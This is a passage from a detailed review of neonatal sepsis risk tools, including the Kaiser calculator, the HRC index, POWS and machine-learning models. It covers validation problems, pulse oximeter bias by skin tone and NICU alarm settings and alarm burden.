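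Some missed cases come from wrong or missing information about the mother. Escobar and colleagues reviewed 55 infected babies in their lowest-risk group. Twenty had group B *Streptococcus*, although their mothers had tested negative or had never been tested. Entering a positive test for those mothers would have moved ten of the 55 babies out of the lowest-risk group.

Other methods also miss some infected babies. Achten and colleagues cite a British comparison in which the calculator and the national guideline would each have led to immediate antibiotics for three of six infected babies, although four times as many babies overall were treated under the guideline. Six cases are too few to establish that the two are equally sensitive, but they show that treating more babies doesn't guarantee catching more infections.

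### Does repeated examination catch the rest?

Kaiser Permanente's *General FAQ* tells staff to recalculate the sepsis score whenever the baby's condition changes in the first 24 hours. If a well baby's heart rate goes above 160 at 12 hours of age and stays there for four hours, the baby is reclassified as equivocal and its odds of sepsis rise twelvefold.

Achten and colleagues' data partly support this defence. Among 104 infected babies who weren't clinically ill at first and whose risk was below 3 per 1,000, 62% had shown signs of illness by 24 hours and 77% by 48 hours. Some of the others may have stayed well because doctors treated them early. Three of the studies, covering 118 infected babies, reported on deaths and serious illness. Three babies died, all of them already ill at birth, so there was no reported case in which waiting for signs did harm.

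Observation may account for much of the calculator's benefit. In *Neonatal Early Onset Sepsis (EOS) Calculator plus Universal Serial Physical Examination (SPE)*, a Milan hospital introduced the calculator first and added repeated examinations of every baby later. Antibiotic use fell from 8.5% to 7.3% with the calculator, then to 1.4% with the examinations added. Each period covered only about 1,000 babies, and the rate of fever among mothers differed between periods, so the exact figures are uncertain.

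Relying on later checks is a problem because the calculator also helps decide how often they happen. A baby with a low score gets routine care, so the infected babies whose risk it underestimates most get the fewest checks. Achten and colleagues warn against a "false sense of security" and recommend that staff observe every baby for signs of illness for at least 24 hours. In the Dutch trial, nurses checked vital signs every three hours, and babies in the calculator hospitals stayed under observation for at least 24 hours. The trial's reassuring result may not hold in a hospital that sends low-risk babies home after six hours.

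The blood cultures that the calculator recommends for the middle group seem to add little protection. One of the 1,259 such cultures in the studies that Achten and colleagues reviewed was positive, and it came from the Kaiser baby with a risk of 2.3. The Dutch trial dropped these cultures and relied on observation.

### Babies of mothers with chorioamnionitis

The calculator differs most from older practice in how it handles a mother's diagnosis of chorioamnionitis. Under the older guidelines, doctors gave antibiotics to as many as 1,400 well-looking babies of mothers with this diagnosis for every proven infection, according to AAFP's *Neonatal Early-Onset Sepsis Calculator*. The calculator's developers left the diagnosis out because doctors apply it inconsistently, and used the mother's temperature and the time since her waters broke instead.

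If the mother in the earlier example had a temperature of 102.2°F (39°C), her baby's risk at birth would be 3.4 per 1,000. A reassuring examination would lower it to 1.4, so staff would take a blood culture but give no antibiotics. Under the older guidelines, they would have given the baby antibiotics.

Some of these babies turn out to be infected. *Antibiotic Management for Early-Onset Sepsis in Neonates* describes a study by Sloane and colleagues of babies whose mothers had chorioamnionitis. When the incidence was set at 0.5 per 1,000, the calculator recommended antibiotics for 289 babies but missed two with positive cultures. When it was set at 4 per 1,000, the calculator recommended them for 533.

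Entering 4 because these babies are at high risk counts the mother's fever twice, since the formula already includes her temperature. This effectively lowers the treatment threshold, which a hospital could reasonably choose to do, but the resulting number is no longer a realistic estimate of the baby's risk.

Drugs that reduce fever can make the estimate too low, because they lower the mother's temperature without removing the infection. A drop of 1°F cuts the estimated odds of infection by more than half. Kaiser Permanente acknowledges that the model would perform differently in hospitals that routinely give these drugs in labour. It also accepts that clinicians should ignore the estimate in some cases, such as when the mother has bacteria in her blood and low blood pressure.

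### Hospitals rarely know their own incidence

A hospital outside California is supposed to enter its own rate of early-onset sepsis, but the disease is so rare that few hospitals can measure their rate. *Antibiotic Management for Early-Onset Sepsis in Neonates* describes a study of 8,856 births with seven proven infections, a rate of 0.8 per 1,000. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 1.6 per 1,000.

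With the incidence set at 0.5, the calculator would have recommended antibiotics for two of those seven babies. At 0.8, it would have recommended them for four and still assigned one to routine care. Pooling data from several years or neighbouring hospitals would give a steadier estimate of incidence, but could hide real differences between them.

### When doctors depart from the advice

In the Dutch trial, doctors went against the calculator's advice for 49 of 915 babies, or about 5%. They gave antibiotics to 40 babies for whom it didn't recommend them and withheld them from nine for whom it did. Doctors in the guideline hospitals went against the guideline more often, for 114 babies. They withheld recommended antibiotics from 62 and gave antibiotics that weren't recommended to 52.

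The calculator advised against antibiotics for the great majority of babies, so doctors had far more chances to reject advice to withhold them than advice to give them. The 40 extra treatments therefore don't mean that doctors found advice to withhold especially hard to accept. Judging from the total number treated, doctors seem to have rejected about one in 20 recommendations to withhold antibiotics and about one in five recommendations to give them. Doctors at the guideline hospitals also rejected about one in five recommendations to treat.

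Doctors rarely departed from the trial's protocol, but their overrides probably account for much of the antibiotic use that remained in the calculator hospitals. Among babies who stayed within the protocol, 3.8% got antibiotics in the first 24 hours, compared with 7.2% of all babies in those hospitals. The published results don't report separate outcomes for the babies whose doctors overrode the protocol, so nobody can tell whether the doctors were right. Across both groups of hospitals, the reason was unknown for 130 of 163 departures. The most common known reason was that the baby looked well despite its risk factors.

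Following the calculator usually means leaving a baby untreated, while a high HRC index calls for something extra, such as an examination or a blood culture. If the calculator's estimate is too low, a nurse has to notice that the baby has changed and someone has to enter the change, because the estimate doesn't update automatically.

Doctors also learn more from missed infections than from unnecessary treatment. When a baby given antibiotics against the calculator's advice goes home well, the treatment can look like a success even if there was never an infection. But everyone on the ward will know within days if a doctor withholds antibiotics and the baby becomes seriously ill. Experience could therefore push doctors back towards treating too many babies, even if the calculator's advice is sound. A hospital can counter this by tracking unnecessary treatment and late diagnoses together. Van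 der Weijden and colleagues note that NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England, requires hospitals using the calculator to monitor its results as they go.

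## Checking whether a system works for other babies and other hospitals

The Kaiser calculator seems to have caught a smaller share of infections in other hospitals' records than in its developers' own, and scores built on monitor signals can lose accuracy in the same way. Developers fitted both the HRC index and POWS using data from babies of very low birth weight, but NICUs also treat babies born near term and premature babies who have been growing for months. Kumar and colleagues point out that most sepsis evaluations involve these lower-risk babies, so most unnecessary antibiotics go to them.

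### The St. Louis test of POWS

Kumar and colleagues studied 191 evaluations for suspected sepsis in 136 babies at St. Louis Children's Hospital. They chose a POWS of 2.9 as the threshold because it gave the best combination of sensitivity (71%) and specificity (81%) in their own data. The table splits the results by postmenstrual age. The figures for the middle group come from subtracting the other two groups from the totals.

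| Postmenstrual age | Evaluations | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32 weeks | 66 | 13 | 92.3% (12 of 13) | 66% | 12 of 30 |
| 32 to 35 weeks | 32 | 3 | 2 of 3 | 90% | 2 of 5 |
| 36 weeks or more | 93 | 5 | 20% (1 of 5) | 88% | 1 of 12 |

The 20% sensitivity in the oldest group comes from detecting one of five cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. But if the score were equally sensitive in the youngest and oldest babies, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The drop is probably real, though its size is unknown.

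A low score gave doctors almost no information about whether the oldest babies had sepsis. Of the 93 evaluations at 36 weeks or more, 5.4% ended in a sepsis diagnosis, compared with 4.9% of the 81 of these with a score below 2.9.

The researchers suggest that a high POWS score could justify calling extra staff to the bedside, and that a low one could support a less intensive approach. Extra staff might help, since babies with sepsis waited longer for their first antibiotic dose than the others (a median of 80 minutes, compared with 60), perhaps because it is difficult to take blood from the smallest and sickest babies. But a low score gave no real reassurance in babies of 36 weeks or more, who accounted for nearly half of the evaluations. Kumar and colleagues say that POWS should not discourage doctors from evaluating or treating a baby they are worried about.

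### Why accuracy might fall as babies mature

The pattern that POWS detects may occur mostly in immature babies. Kumar and colleagues suggest that very low birth weight babies have exaggerated heart rate responses to infection because their nervous and immune systems are still developing. Among babies under 32 weeks, the average score was 3.00 points higher in those with sepsis than in those without. The difference was 1.57 points at 32 to 35 weeks, and from 36 weeks babies with sepsis averaged 0.28 points lower than those without.

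Scores also fell as babies matured, by about 0.054 points a week, whether or not they had sepsis, so older babies are slightly less likely to reach a fixed threshold. The researchers propose studying thresholds adjusted for age, but ten weeks of growth lowers the score by only about half a point. If septic babies near term really score no higher than the others, no threshold will separate them, and developers would need to refit the model using data from older babies.

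Sepsis was also rarer in the older group, which lowers the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) but does not by itself change the sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases that are flagged). If POWS had worked as well in the oldest babies as in the youngest, the lower rate of sepsis would still have cut the positive predictive value from 40% to about 13%. The actual figure was 8%, so the lower rate explains most of the fall.

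The HRC index shows a similar pattern. *Monitoring of heart rate characteristics to detect neonatal sepsis* (Rio, Ramelet and colleagues, 2022) compared 59 babies with culture-proven late-onset sepsis with 123 similar babies without it. A baby's score counted as high if its highest value over 48 hours was above 2. Sensitivity was 76% in babies born before 28 weeks and 25% in those born after 32 weeks, while specificity rose from 63% to 97%.

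Both studies suggest that a low score does little to rule out infection in more mature babies, but their results for high scores differ. In Rio and colleagues' study, among babies born after 32 weeks, a high score was about eight times as common in infected babies as in uninfected ones. Among those born before 28 weeks, it was only twice as common. In the St. Louis study, the ratio was 1.6 in the oldest group and 2.7 in the youngest. Either result could be misleading because so few of the older babies had infections.

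The studies also measured maturity differently. Rio and colleagues used gestational age at birth. Kumar and colleagues found that the baby's current maturity affected accuracy and concluded that gestational age at birth did not. Their evidence against an effect of gestational age is weak, because the test gave P = 0.064 with only 21 sepsis cases. For now, a hospital should check whether accuracy varies with either measure.

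### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

POWS and ordinary oxygen alarms both depend on the pulse oximeter. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs some of the oximeter's light, so the device may overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Skin tone may affect accuracy of blood oxygen measurement in children* (2025) reports on a study of 320 patients under 21 who were having a heart procedure. One of two widely used oximeters missed low oxygen in 7% of patients with the darkest skin and in none of those with the lightest.

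Some of the most detailed evidence on premature babies comes from the St. Louis unit where Kumar and colleagues later tested POWS. Vesoulis, Tims and colleagues (2021), in *Racial discrepancy in pulse oximeter accuracy in preterm infants*, compared 4,387 oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from 294 babies born before 32 weeks. On average, the oximeter read 1.73 percentage points too high in Black babies and 0.72 points too high in White babies.

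Vesoulis and colleagues also counted cases of hidden low oxygen, in which the oximeter read 90% or more although the true saturation was below 85%. These made up 9.2% of samples from Black babies and 7.7% of those from White babies, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.08). The difference also doesn't show that the oximeter was more likely to miss low oxygen in Black babies, because their oxygen was truly low more often, in 15.2% of samples compared with 12.5%. When oxygen was low, the oximeter missed it most of the time in both groups, in 60% of samples from Black babies and 62% of those from White babies.

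Other studies of newborns conflict:

- Groomes, Watson and Schulz (2022), in *Increased risk of pulse oximeter bias in Black versus White preterm infants*, also report more bias in Black babies.
- Foglia, Whyte and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Skin Pigmentation on the Accuracy of Pulse Oximetry*, compared babies with dark and light skin who had low oxygen. They found no significant difference with either of two brands, Masimo and Nellcor.
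- A 2026 study funded by the NIH, which the manufacturer Masimo describes in a press release, found no meaningful difference by skin tone in 136 readings from 70 newborns. Masimo's device read about 1 point too low on average.

The 2026 study measured skin colour with an instrument, which is better than relying on race as recorded by parents or hospitals. But it was small, with a planned size of 163 newborns according to its registration page at UC Davis. Only one of the 136 readings met the study's definition of hidden low oxygen, so the study can't show whether such cases are more common in babies with darker skin.

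Differences between devices could explain some of the conflict. King, Dove and colleagues (2025) simulated the weak circulation and translucent tissue of newborns and found that Nellcor and Masimo systems had different errors. However, Vesoulis and colleagues found a racial gap with a Nellcor device and Foglia and colleagues did not, so brand can't explain all of it. An average gap of about one point seems plausible for some devices, but a hospital can't assume whether its own oximeters have it.

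### What a one-point error does to alarms and scores

In Vesoulis and colleagues' study, the low-oxygen alarm was set at 88%. With the average errors they found, it would sound at a true saturation of about 86.3% in a Black baby and 87.3% in a White baby. Staff aim to keep babies only a few points above the alarm limit, so even a small shift can affect many alarms.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* shows the effect in adults, with five fingertip devices reading 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on darker skin. Those small differences led to substantially more missed cases of low oxygen and fewer false alarms. A hospital that judged its oximeters only by false alarms would therefore think they worked better on patients with darker skin.

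A reading that is too high also sets off the upper alarm, at 96%, too soon, and staff may then reduce the oxygen of a baby who has less than the screen suggests. Vesoulis and colleagues cite trials in which researchers altered oximeter displays to keep the oxygen saturation of two groups of babies about 2.5 to 3 points apart. In the group with lower saturation, 23.1% died, compared with 15.9% in the other. A one-point error is about a third of that gap in saturation, though the harm may not shrink in proportion.

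Clinicians are unlikely to correct for the error themselves. In *Awareness of racial bias in pulse oximetry*, a survey of 120 neonatologists, 45% agreed that skin tone can bias oximeter readings, and fewer than half of those who knew about the bias could say which way it went.

Oximeter error probably affects POWS less than it affects alarms. If an oximeter always reads one point too high, the average SpO2 rises by a point, but the readings' spread, lopsidedness and correlation with heart rate stay the same. An error that grows as oxygen falls would be more serious, because it would make each dip look shallower. Vesoulis and colleagues found that the gap between Black and White babies widened at lower readings. Still, removing SpO2 from POWS lowered its AUC by only about 0.02 in the Virginia data, so even a distorted oxygen signal may not change the overall ranking much.

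However, an overall figure could hide a larger effect in one group. Kumar and colleagues recorded race but did not report the accuracy of POWS by race. Their data include 47 evaluations of Black babies, eight of which ended in a sepsis diagnosis, and this is too few for a useful comparison.

### Are monitor signals less biased than medical records?

Moorman criticises health records for reflecting what staff chose to measure, which suggests that signals taken directly from the body should be less biased. This is at least partly right. Ndubuisi, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal Sepsis Prediction*, explain that when each nurse has too many patients, notes are often missing or incomplete, and staff sometimes copy old entries forward. A model that uses those notes will have the least information about babies in the busiest units, whereas a monitor keeps recording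 while the nurse is with another baby.

But a monitor can introduce its own biases, as the oximeter studies suggest, and staff also influence the signals. During Vesoulis and colleagues' study, the St. Louis unit aimed for an SpO2 of 90% to 95% until babies reached 35 weeks' postmenstrual age, and then allowed up to 100%. If the unit kept that policy, some of the change in POWS as babies matured could reflect the new oxygen target rather than their development.

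Even a perfect signal wouldn't remove the bias in the diagnoses that developers use to train and test a score. If doctors in one hospital are slower to suspect sepsis in some babies, or quicker to stop their antibiotics, those babies' illnesses may count as "no sepsis" whatever the monitor recorded. Using monitor signals avoids the problem of missing notes, but it doesn't by itself make a score fair.

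### What changes from one hospital to another

A score can give different results in two hospitals even if the babies are identical, because the equipment and software settings differ. *Cardiorespiratory signature of neonatal sepsis*, by Kausch, Brandberg and colleagues, reports the original three-hospital test of POWS, in which the software used a heart rate and SpO2 reading every two seconds. In Kumar and colleagues' study, it had one every five seconds. That cuts the readings in each 10-minute window from 300 to 120, and a very brief dip could fall between two of them.

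Kumar and colleagues also averaged the score over one hour instead of four and left out the final adjustment, so a score of 6 doesn't mean the same thing in the two versions. In their study, a threshold of 6 caught 5 of 21 cases, or 24%, compared with 58% in Kausch and colleagues' study of sudden spikes. The babies and the definition of sepsis also differed, so nobody can tell how much of that gap came from the different calculations.

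The definition of sepsis alone can change its apparent rate several times over. Of the 191 St. Louis evaluations, 14 (7%) found bacteria in the blood. Kumar and colleagues also counted seven babies who had negative cultures but at least five days of antibiotics, which brought the total to 21 (11%). Another 50 babies had infections elsewhere, including urinary infections, pneumonia and two cases of meningitis. Kumar and colleagues classified them as not having sepsis, so a high score in a baby with meningitis counted as a false alarm. Including these 50 babies would raise the total to 71 (37%).

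The bacteria that cause infections also differ between hospitals. *Staphylococcus aureus* was the most common cause of culture-positive sepsis in Kumar and colleagues' study, with 4 of 14 cases. *Development and validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 183 catheter infections in five hospitals in the Chinese province of Henan. Half of the microbes behind those infections were Gram-negative, and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* alone accounted for 28%. Gram-negative sepsis can kill quickly. A score developed where slower infections are common might give less warning in Henan, or it might do better there because the disturbance in heart rate is larger, and only a local test could show which.

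### Testing where nurses and cultures are scarce

Hospitals with high rates of neonatal sepsis often have little equipment for predicting it. Ndubuisi and colleagues cite rates of 49 to 170 cases per 1,000 live births in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 1 to 4 in well-resourced settings. *Aligning neonatal sepsis triage diagnostics with WHO target product profiles* notes that the heart rate patterns used in scores like the HRC index are harder to measure than heart rate itself and less accessible in those countries. The version of POWS that needs only an oximeter might be more practical, but its published tests were done in American units.

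Researchers have built models from other kinds of data in some of these countries. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Culture-Confirmed Neonatal Sepsis* (Badran, Al-Smadi and colleagues, 2026) cites work from India, Uganda and Ethiopia, and reports models from a university hospital in Jordan. Jordan's hospitals are much less studied than American ones, though it isn't among the poorest countries. The best model used blood tests, birth details and procedures to identify sepsis at the time of a blood culture, with an AUC of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 98%.

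Those results look too good. The researchers had to leave out 3,731 of 7,005 admissions (53%) because they had no blood culture data, so the data don't include babies whom doctors never tested. Among the remaining admissions, 23.5% had sepsis. At that rate, the reported sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 91% would make about 77% of the model's positive results correct, but the paper reports 91%. The figure would be about 91% if half the babies in the test group had sepsis.

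One possible explanation is that artificial cases got into the test data. The researchers created extra sepsis cases by blending the records of real ones, a common way to train a model when a disease is rare. They say they did this only in the training data. If some artificial cases did end up in the test data, the model may have been recognising blended records of babies it had already been trained on.

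Another doubt is that the model's listed inputs include whether the baby was exclusively breastfed at discharge, which nobody can know when taking a blood culture. Badran and colleagues say they excluded this information during development, but the trained model appears to have used it. They tested the model only on babies from the same hospital and say it needs external validation before anyone uses it.

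### How many models have passed an outside test?

Few models for predicting neonatal sepsis appear to have been tested outside the hospital where they were developed. Ndubuisi and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found that most used old records, came from a single hospital and lacked external validation. *Artificial Intelligence for Early Prediction and Diagnosis of Neonatal Sepsis* (2026), which covers 53 studies, concludes that most models are still in development or validation. Neither review formally assessed the studies' risk of bias, so "most" is better read as a general judgement than as a measured rate.

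In a related field, IVTeam's *Central venous catheter related complications in children* summarises a review that found 12 studies with models for predicting blood clots caused by catheters. Four of the models had been externally validated, and most of the studies had a high risk of bias.

Of the systems described so far, only the HRC index and the Kaiser calculator have both external validation and a randomised trial. Researchers give even less attention to calibration than to accuracy in other hospitals, although a doctor who sees "four times the average risk" needs to know whether that is true in their own hospital.

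### The catheter model that "missed 73%" of infections

In November 2026, Yesil reported in *AI Model Misses Most Preterm Catheter Infections* that a highly accurate model had missed up to 73% of infected babies. The figure comes from a study in Henan by Song and colleagues, who built five models to predict bloodstream infections in premature babies with a long, thin catheter running from an arm or leg into a large vein. They used records from 151 infected and 302 uninfected babies at one hospital, then tested the models on 32 infected and 64 uninfected babies from four others.

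The best model correctly classified 90% of the babies in the four other hospitals, but the paper reports its sensitivity as 29%. The lowest sensitivity reported for any of the five models in testing was 27%, which means that model missed 73% of cases, the figure in the news report.

The 90% accuracy and the 29% sensitivity can't both be right. If the model had found 29% of the 32 infected babies, it would have found about nine. Even if it had classified all 64 uninfected babies correctly, its accuracy would have been 73 out of 96, or 76%.

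The likeliest explanation is that the researchers divided by the wrong number. Suppose the model found 28 of the 32 infected babies and wrongly flagged six of the 64 others:

- accuracy = (28 + 58) / 96 = 90%
- share of flags that were correct = 28 / 34 = 82%
- true sensitivity = 28 / 32 = 88%
- infected babies found, as a share of all babies = 28 / 96 = 29%

The first two results match the paper. The last one also matches a figure in the paper, but the paper seems to have mislabeled that figure as sensitivity. The same mistake would explain the results of three of the other four models. The model probably missed only about 12% of infections in the outside hospitals, although Song and colleagues discuss the low reported sensitivity as a real weakness and Yesil repeats that claim.

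Other data in the paper support this. Inserting the catheter took at least 30 minutes in 30 of the 32 infected babies and in only nine of the 64 others. Flagging every baby whose insertion took that long would have found 94% of the infections, with 89% overall accuracy. It would be strange if a model that relied mainly on insertion time had found only 29%. The association is so strong that someone should also check how the hospitals recorded those times.

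### How high accuracy can hide missed infections

Yesil is right that, in general, a model can combine high accuracy with low sensitivity when a disease is rare. But infection wasn't rare in the Henan study's sample, because the researchers chose two uninfected babies for every infected one. In ordinary practice, about 3.8% of premature babies with these catheters at the main hospital developed an infection. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such babies, of whom 38 would be infected.

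| Method | Infected babies flagged | Uninfected babies flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 of 38 | 0 of 962 | 96% |
| Invented model with 29% sensitivity and 98% specificity | 11 of 38 | 19 of 962 | 95% |
| Song and colleagues' best model, with the corrected figures | 33 of 38 | 90 of 962 | 91% |

The method with the highest accuracy finds no infections, while the one with the lowest accuracy finds the most. The corrected model would also raise far more false alarms than the study suggests, with only about 27% of its flags being right rather than 82%.

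Song and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't apply directly to ordinary practice, because they chose the proportion of infected babies in the study. They didn't assess calibration for the same reason. A doctor can therefore use the model to sort babies into higher and lower risk, but not to estimate how likely a particular baby is to become infected.

### A checklist for hospitals

Before using a score developed elsewhere, a hospital could work through these checks:

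- Count the sepsis cases in each group of babies, as well as the babies. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 points takes roughly 60 cases. Kumar and colleagues had five cases at 36 weeks or more in 11 months, so at that rate one hospital would need about 11 years and should pool its data with others.
- Report accuracy separately by gestational age, postmenstrual age and skin tone, and check whether a low score lowers the risk in each group.
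- Choose the threshold before looking at the test results, or test it again on new babies.
- Run the score on the hospital's own monitors, with the sampling rate and averaging time that staff will actually use.
- Compare the hospital's oximeters with arterial blood samples that doctors are already taking, using measured skin colour where possible.
- Repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser definition of sepsis, and list separately the other serious illnesses that the score detects.
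- Remove any information that staff wouldn't have at the moment of prediction.
- Rebuild the table of correct and incorrect results from the published percentages. If the numbers don't fit together, ask the researchers for the original counts.
- Recalculate the expected number of false alarms using the hospital's own rate of sepsis, and compare the predicted risks with what happens to its babies.
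- Run the score on live data for several months without showing it to staff. This reveals missing signals and software faults that tidy historical records can hide, and it gives a realistic count of how often the score would call someone to a bedside.

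## Measuring and reducing the alarm load

A unit with 20 very low birth weight babies would have one spike in POWS every 3.2 days at the rate Kausch and colleagues found. In that time, its ordinary bedside monitors would sound roughly 14,000 to 20,000 threshold alarms, based on rates in two Dutch units. Any warning from a risk score therefore reaches staff among thousands of other alarms, most of which need no response. The main fear is that this load causes alarm fatigue.

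### What counts as one alarm

Researchers usually divide the number of alarms by the time babies spent on a monitor, which gives a rate per patient-hour or per patient-day. Rates from different hospitals are often not comparable because the researchers counted different things.

*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) recorded 565,413 alarms from 49 premature babies in a Nairobi newborn unit over 16,212 hours of monitoring, or about 35 alarms per baby per hour. Of these alarms, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Only 44% made a sound, and the rest just appeared on the screen. The researchers counted a new alarm whenever the type changed, so a single drop in oxygen could count twice if it began as a visual alarm and then became audible.

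Only 98,047 of the Nairobi alarms were for SpO2 and 18,218 for pulse rate. The paper assigns the remaining 449,000 or so to neither. The SpO2 rate, about six per baby per hour, is the better figure to compare with other units. It is still a heavy load. About 13 nurses per shift look after some 60 babies, so if every baby had a monitor, each nurse would be responsible for an SpO2 alarm about every two minutes.

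Three other counts show how much the definition matters. *Does the architectural layout of a NICU affect alarm pressure* (Joshi, van Straaten and colleagues, 2018) compared two Dutch units, an open-bay unit in Zwolle and a single-room unit in Veldhoven. *The Physiological Effects of an Adjusted Alarm Architecture* (Kalden, Goos and colleagues, 2025) studied eight beds at Erasmus MC, the Rotterdam hospital that combined the HRC index with blood tests. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) studied a unit at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota.

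| Unit | Alarms per baby per day | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | 837 | All oximeter alarms, visual or audible |
| Nairobi | 145 | SpO2 alarms only |
| Rotterdam | 358 (median) | All monitor alarms, including technical faults |
| Mayo Clinic | 336 | Lower-priority SpO2 alarms that stopped by themselves, in babies on extra oxygen |
| Zwolle | 313 | Critical and lower-priority monitor alarms |
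| Veldhoven | 217 | Critical and lower-priority monitor alarms |

Monitors can also produce far more alarms than reach a nurse. In Veldhoven, only critical alarms went to the nurses' handsets. A nurse with two babies would have received about 28 of them in an eight-hour shift, while the babies' two monitors sounded about 145 alarms of both kinds.

A false alarm is different from a nonactionable one. Fontana Stiglich, Brener Dik and colleagues (2024), in *The Alarm Fatigue Challenge in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, call an alarm false if an equipment problem caused it, such as a loose sensor. If the baby's oxygen did drop but recovered without help, the alarm was true but nonactionable. Better sensors can reduce false alarms, but they can't prevent alarms for real drops that resolve without help.

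At the Mayo Clinic, three members of the project team spent an hour watching what staff did about 179 lower-priority SpO2 alarms. Of the 131 that stopped by themselves, 3 needed action, as did 24 of the 48 that staff silenced. So about 15% of the alarms needed action, but people can tell which alarms are nonactionable only afterwards.

### How settings create or suppress alarms

Three settings determine whether a drop in SpO2 sets off an alarm. The limit is the value the reading must cross. The delay is how long the reading must stay beyond the limit before the monitor sounds. The averaging time is how many seconds of signal the oximeter combines into each reading.

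Suppose a monitor has a lower limit of 85%, and a baby's SpO2 falls below it three times in five minutes. The table shows what staff would hear with a delay of 10 or 20 seconds.

| Time below 85% | 10-second delay | 20-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0:30 to 0:42 (12 seconds) | Sounds at 0:40 for 2 seconds | Silent |
| 1:30 to 1:48 (18 seconds) | Sounds at 1:40 for 8 seconds | Silent |
| 3:00 to 4:30 (90 seconds) | Sounds at 3:10 for 80 seconds | Sounds at 3:20 for 70 seconds |

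The longer delay removes two of the three alarms, both for dips that ended before anyone could have done much. It also means staff learn of the serious drop ten seconds later.

Another weakness of a simple delay is that the timer restarts whenever the reading recovers. If a baby's SpO2 were below the limit for 18 of every 25 seconds, a monitor with a 20-second delay would never sound an alarm, although the baby would be short of oxygen 72% of the time.

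A longer averaging time also reduces alarms, but it does so by changing the reading. Suppose a baby's saturation drops from 92% to 76% for six seconds and then recovers. An oximeter that averages over four seconds will briefly show 76%, while one that averages over ten seconds will never show less than 82%. *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU*, a study from the University of Virginia, warns that longer averaging may mask fluctuations in oxygen. A delay seems preferable because it holds back the sound but leaves the reading accurate. Longer averaging could also affect POWS, which uses the spread and lopsidedness of the same readings.

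Alarm limits matter as much as timing. The Mayo Clinic team changed its settings in steps and measured each result over 30 patient-days. The babies' SpO2 target stayed at 90% to 95% throughout.

| Alarm limits | Delay, low / high | Sensor | Alarms per patient-hour | Time in target range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–95% | 10 s / 10 s | Old | 14 | 50% |
| 88–97% | 10 s / 10 s | Old | 10 | 47% |
| 88–97% | 10 s / 10 s | New | 8 | 54% |
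| 88–97% | 20 s / 10 s | Old | 6 | 49% |
| 88–97% | 20 s / 10 s | New | 8 | 51% |
| 86–97% | 20 s / 20 s | New | 5 | 50% |

Widening the limits cut the rate from 14 alarms per hour to 10, and doubling the delay for low readings cut it from 10 to 6. The new sensor had no consistent effect, since the rate fell when the team introduced it with the short delay and rose when they did so with the long one. With so few babies in each step, differences of one or two alarms per hour could easily be due to chance.

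A unit in Ann Arbor, Michigan, narrowed its oxygen saturation (SpO2) limits to protect babies from too much oxygen, which can contribute to retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Becker's Hospital Review reports that alarms for high SpO2 rose from 78 to 105 per patient-day. The unit then changed the rules for these alarms, which substantially reduced the number that reached staff. In a pilot, it also set limits for individual babies using charts of their past readings. Those babies had fewer alarms and spent more time in the target range. Anastasia Ketko, the study's lead author, said in Healio's *Hyperoxia alarms in NICUs may impact patients negatively* (2015) that a project with one goal needs to track what else it might make worse.

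Some alarms serve no purpose. In Nairobi, 57% of SpO2 alarms were for high readings. A high reading is a concern when a baby is receiving extra oxygen, but it is reassuring when the baby is breathing ordinary air. Under the study protocol, staff were supposed to turn off the upper limit for babies on ordinary air, but they didn't do so consistently. Masabo and colleagues recommend a 15-second alarm delay, but their list of settings already includes one. That delay may have held back only the sound, which would explain why they recorded so many alarms lasting a few seconds.

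### Open bays and single rooms

Many hospitals are replacing open bays with single rooms, which are quieter and give families privacy. A comparison by Joshi and colleagues suggests that this move changes the number of alarms, mostly because the hospital chooses different alarm settings. The open-bay unit in Zwolle had 44% more audible alarms per baby per day, while the single-room unit in Veldhoven had about two and a half times as many critical low-oxygen alarms.

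| Alarm | Veldhoven, single rooms | Zwolle, open bay |
|---|---|---|
| Critical low SpO2 (below 80%) | 31.8 a day, 10 s delay | 13.2 a day, 20 s delay |
| Critical slow heart rate (below 80 beats per minute) | 7.3 a day, no delay | 7.1 a day, no delay |
| Lower-priority low SpO2 | 89 a day, limit 85%, 15 s delay | 122 a day, limit 88%, 10 s delay |
| High SpO2 | 53 a day, limit 95%, 15 s delay | 101 a day, limit 95%, 10 s delay |

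The slow-heart-rate alarms are a useful check because both units used the same limit and no delay. The units had almost identical rates of these alarms, so their babies were probably similar, and the differences in other alarms probably come largely from the settings. In each row for low oxygen, the unit with the shorter delay had more alarms.

A five-second difference in delay seems too small to explain the gap in high-SpO2 alarms. Joshi and colleagues suggest that nurses in Zwolle were responding to the many low-oxygen alarms by turning up the oxygen, which then pushed saturation too high. If so, the low-oxygen alarms were helping to cause the high-oxygen ones, and automatic oxygen control might also interrupt that cycle.

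Layout has a more direct effect on who hears the alarms. In Zwolle, each room held six beds, so a baby or nurse could hear nearly 1,900 alarms a day. A baby alone in a room in Veldhoven would hear about 217 from its own monitor, plus any from a ventilator. But a nurse in Veldhoven often couldn't see the baby and had to walk down a corridor to check, which is probably why the unit preferred a shorter delay for critical alarms.

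### Do frequent alarms make nurses slower?

To establish alarm fatigue, researchers have to show that nurses respond more slowly because of the unimportant alarms they heard earlier. Slow responses alone don't prove it, because a nurse might be busy with another baby or might have judged correctly that the alarm could wait.

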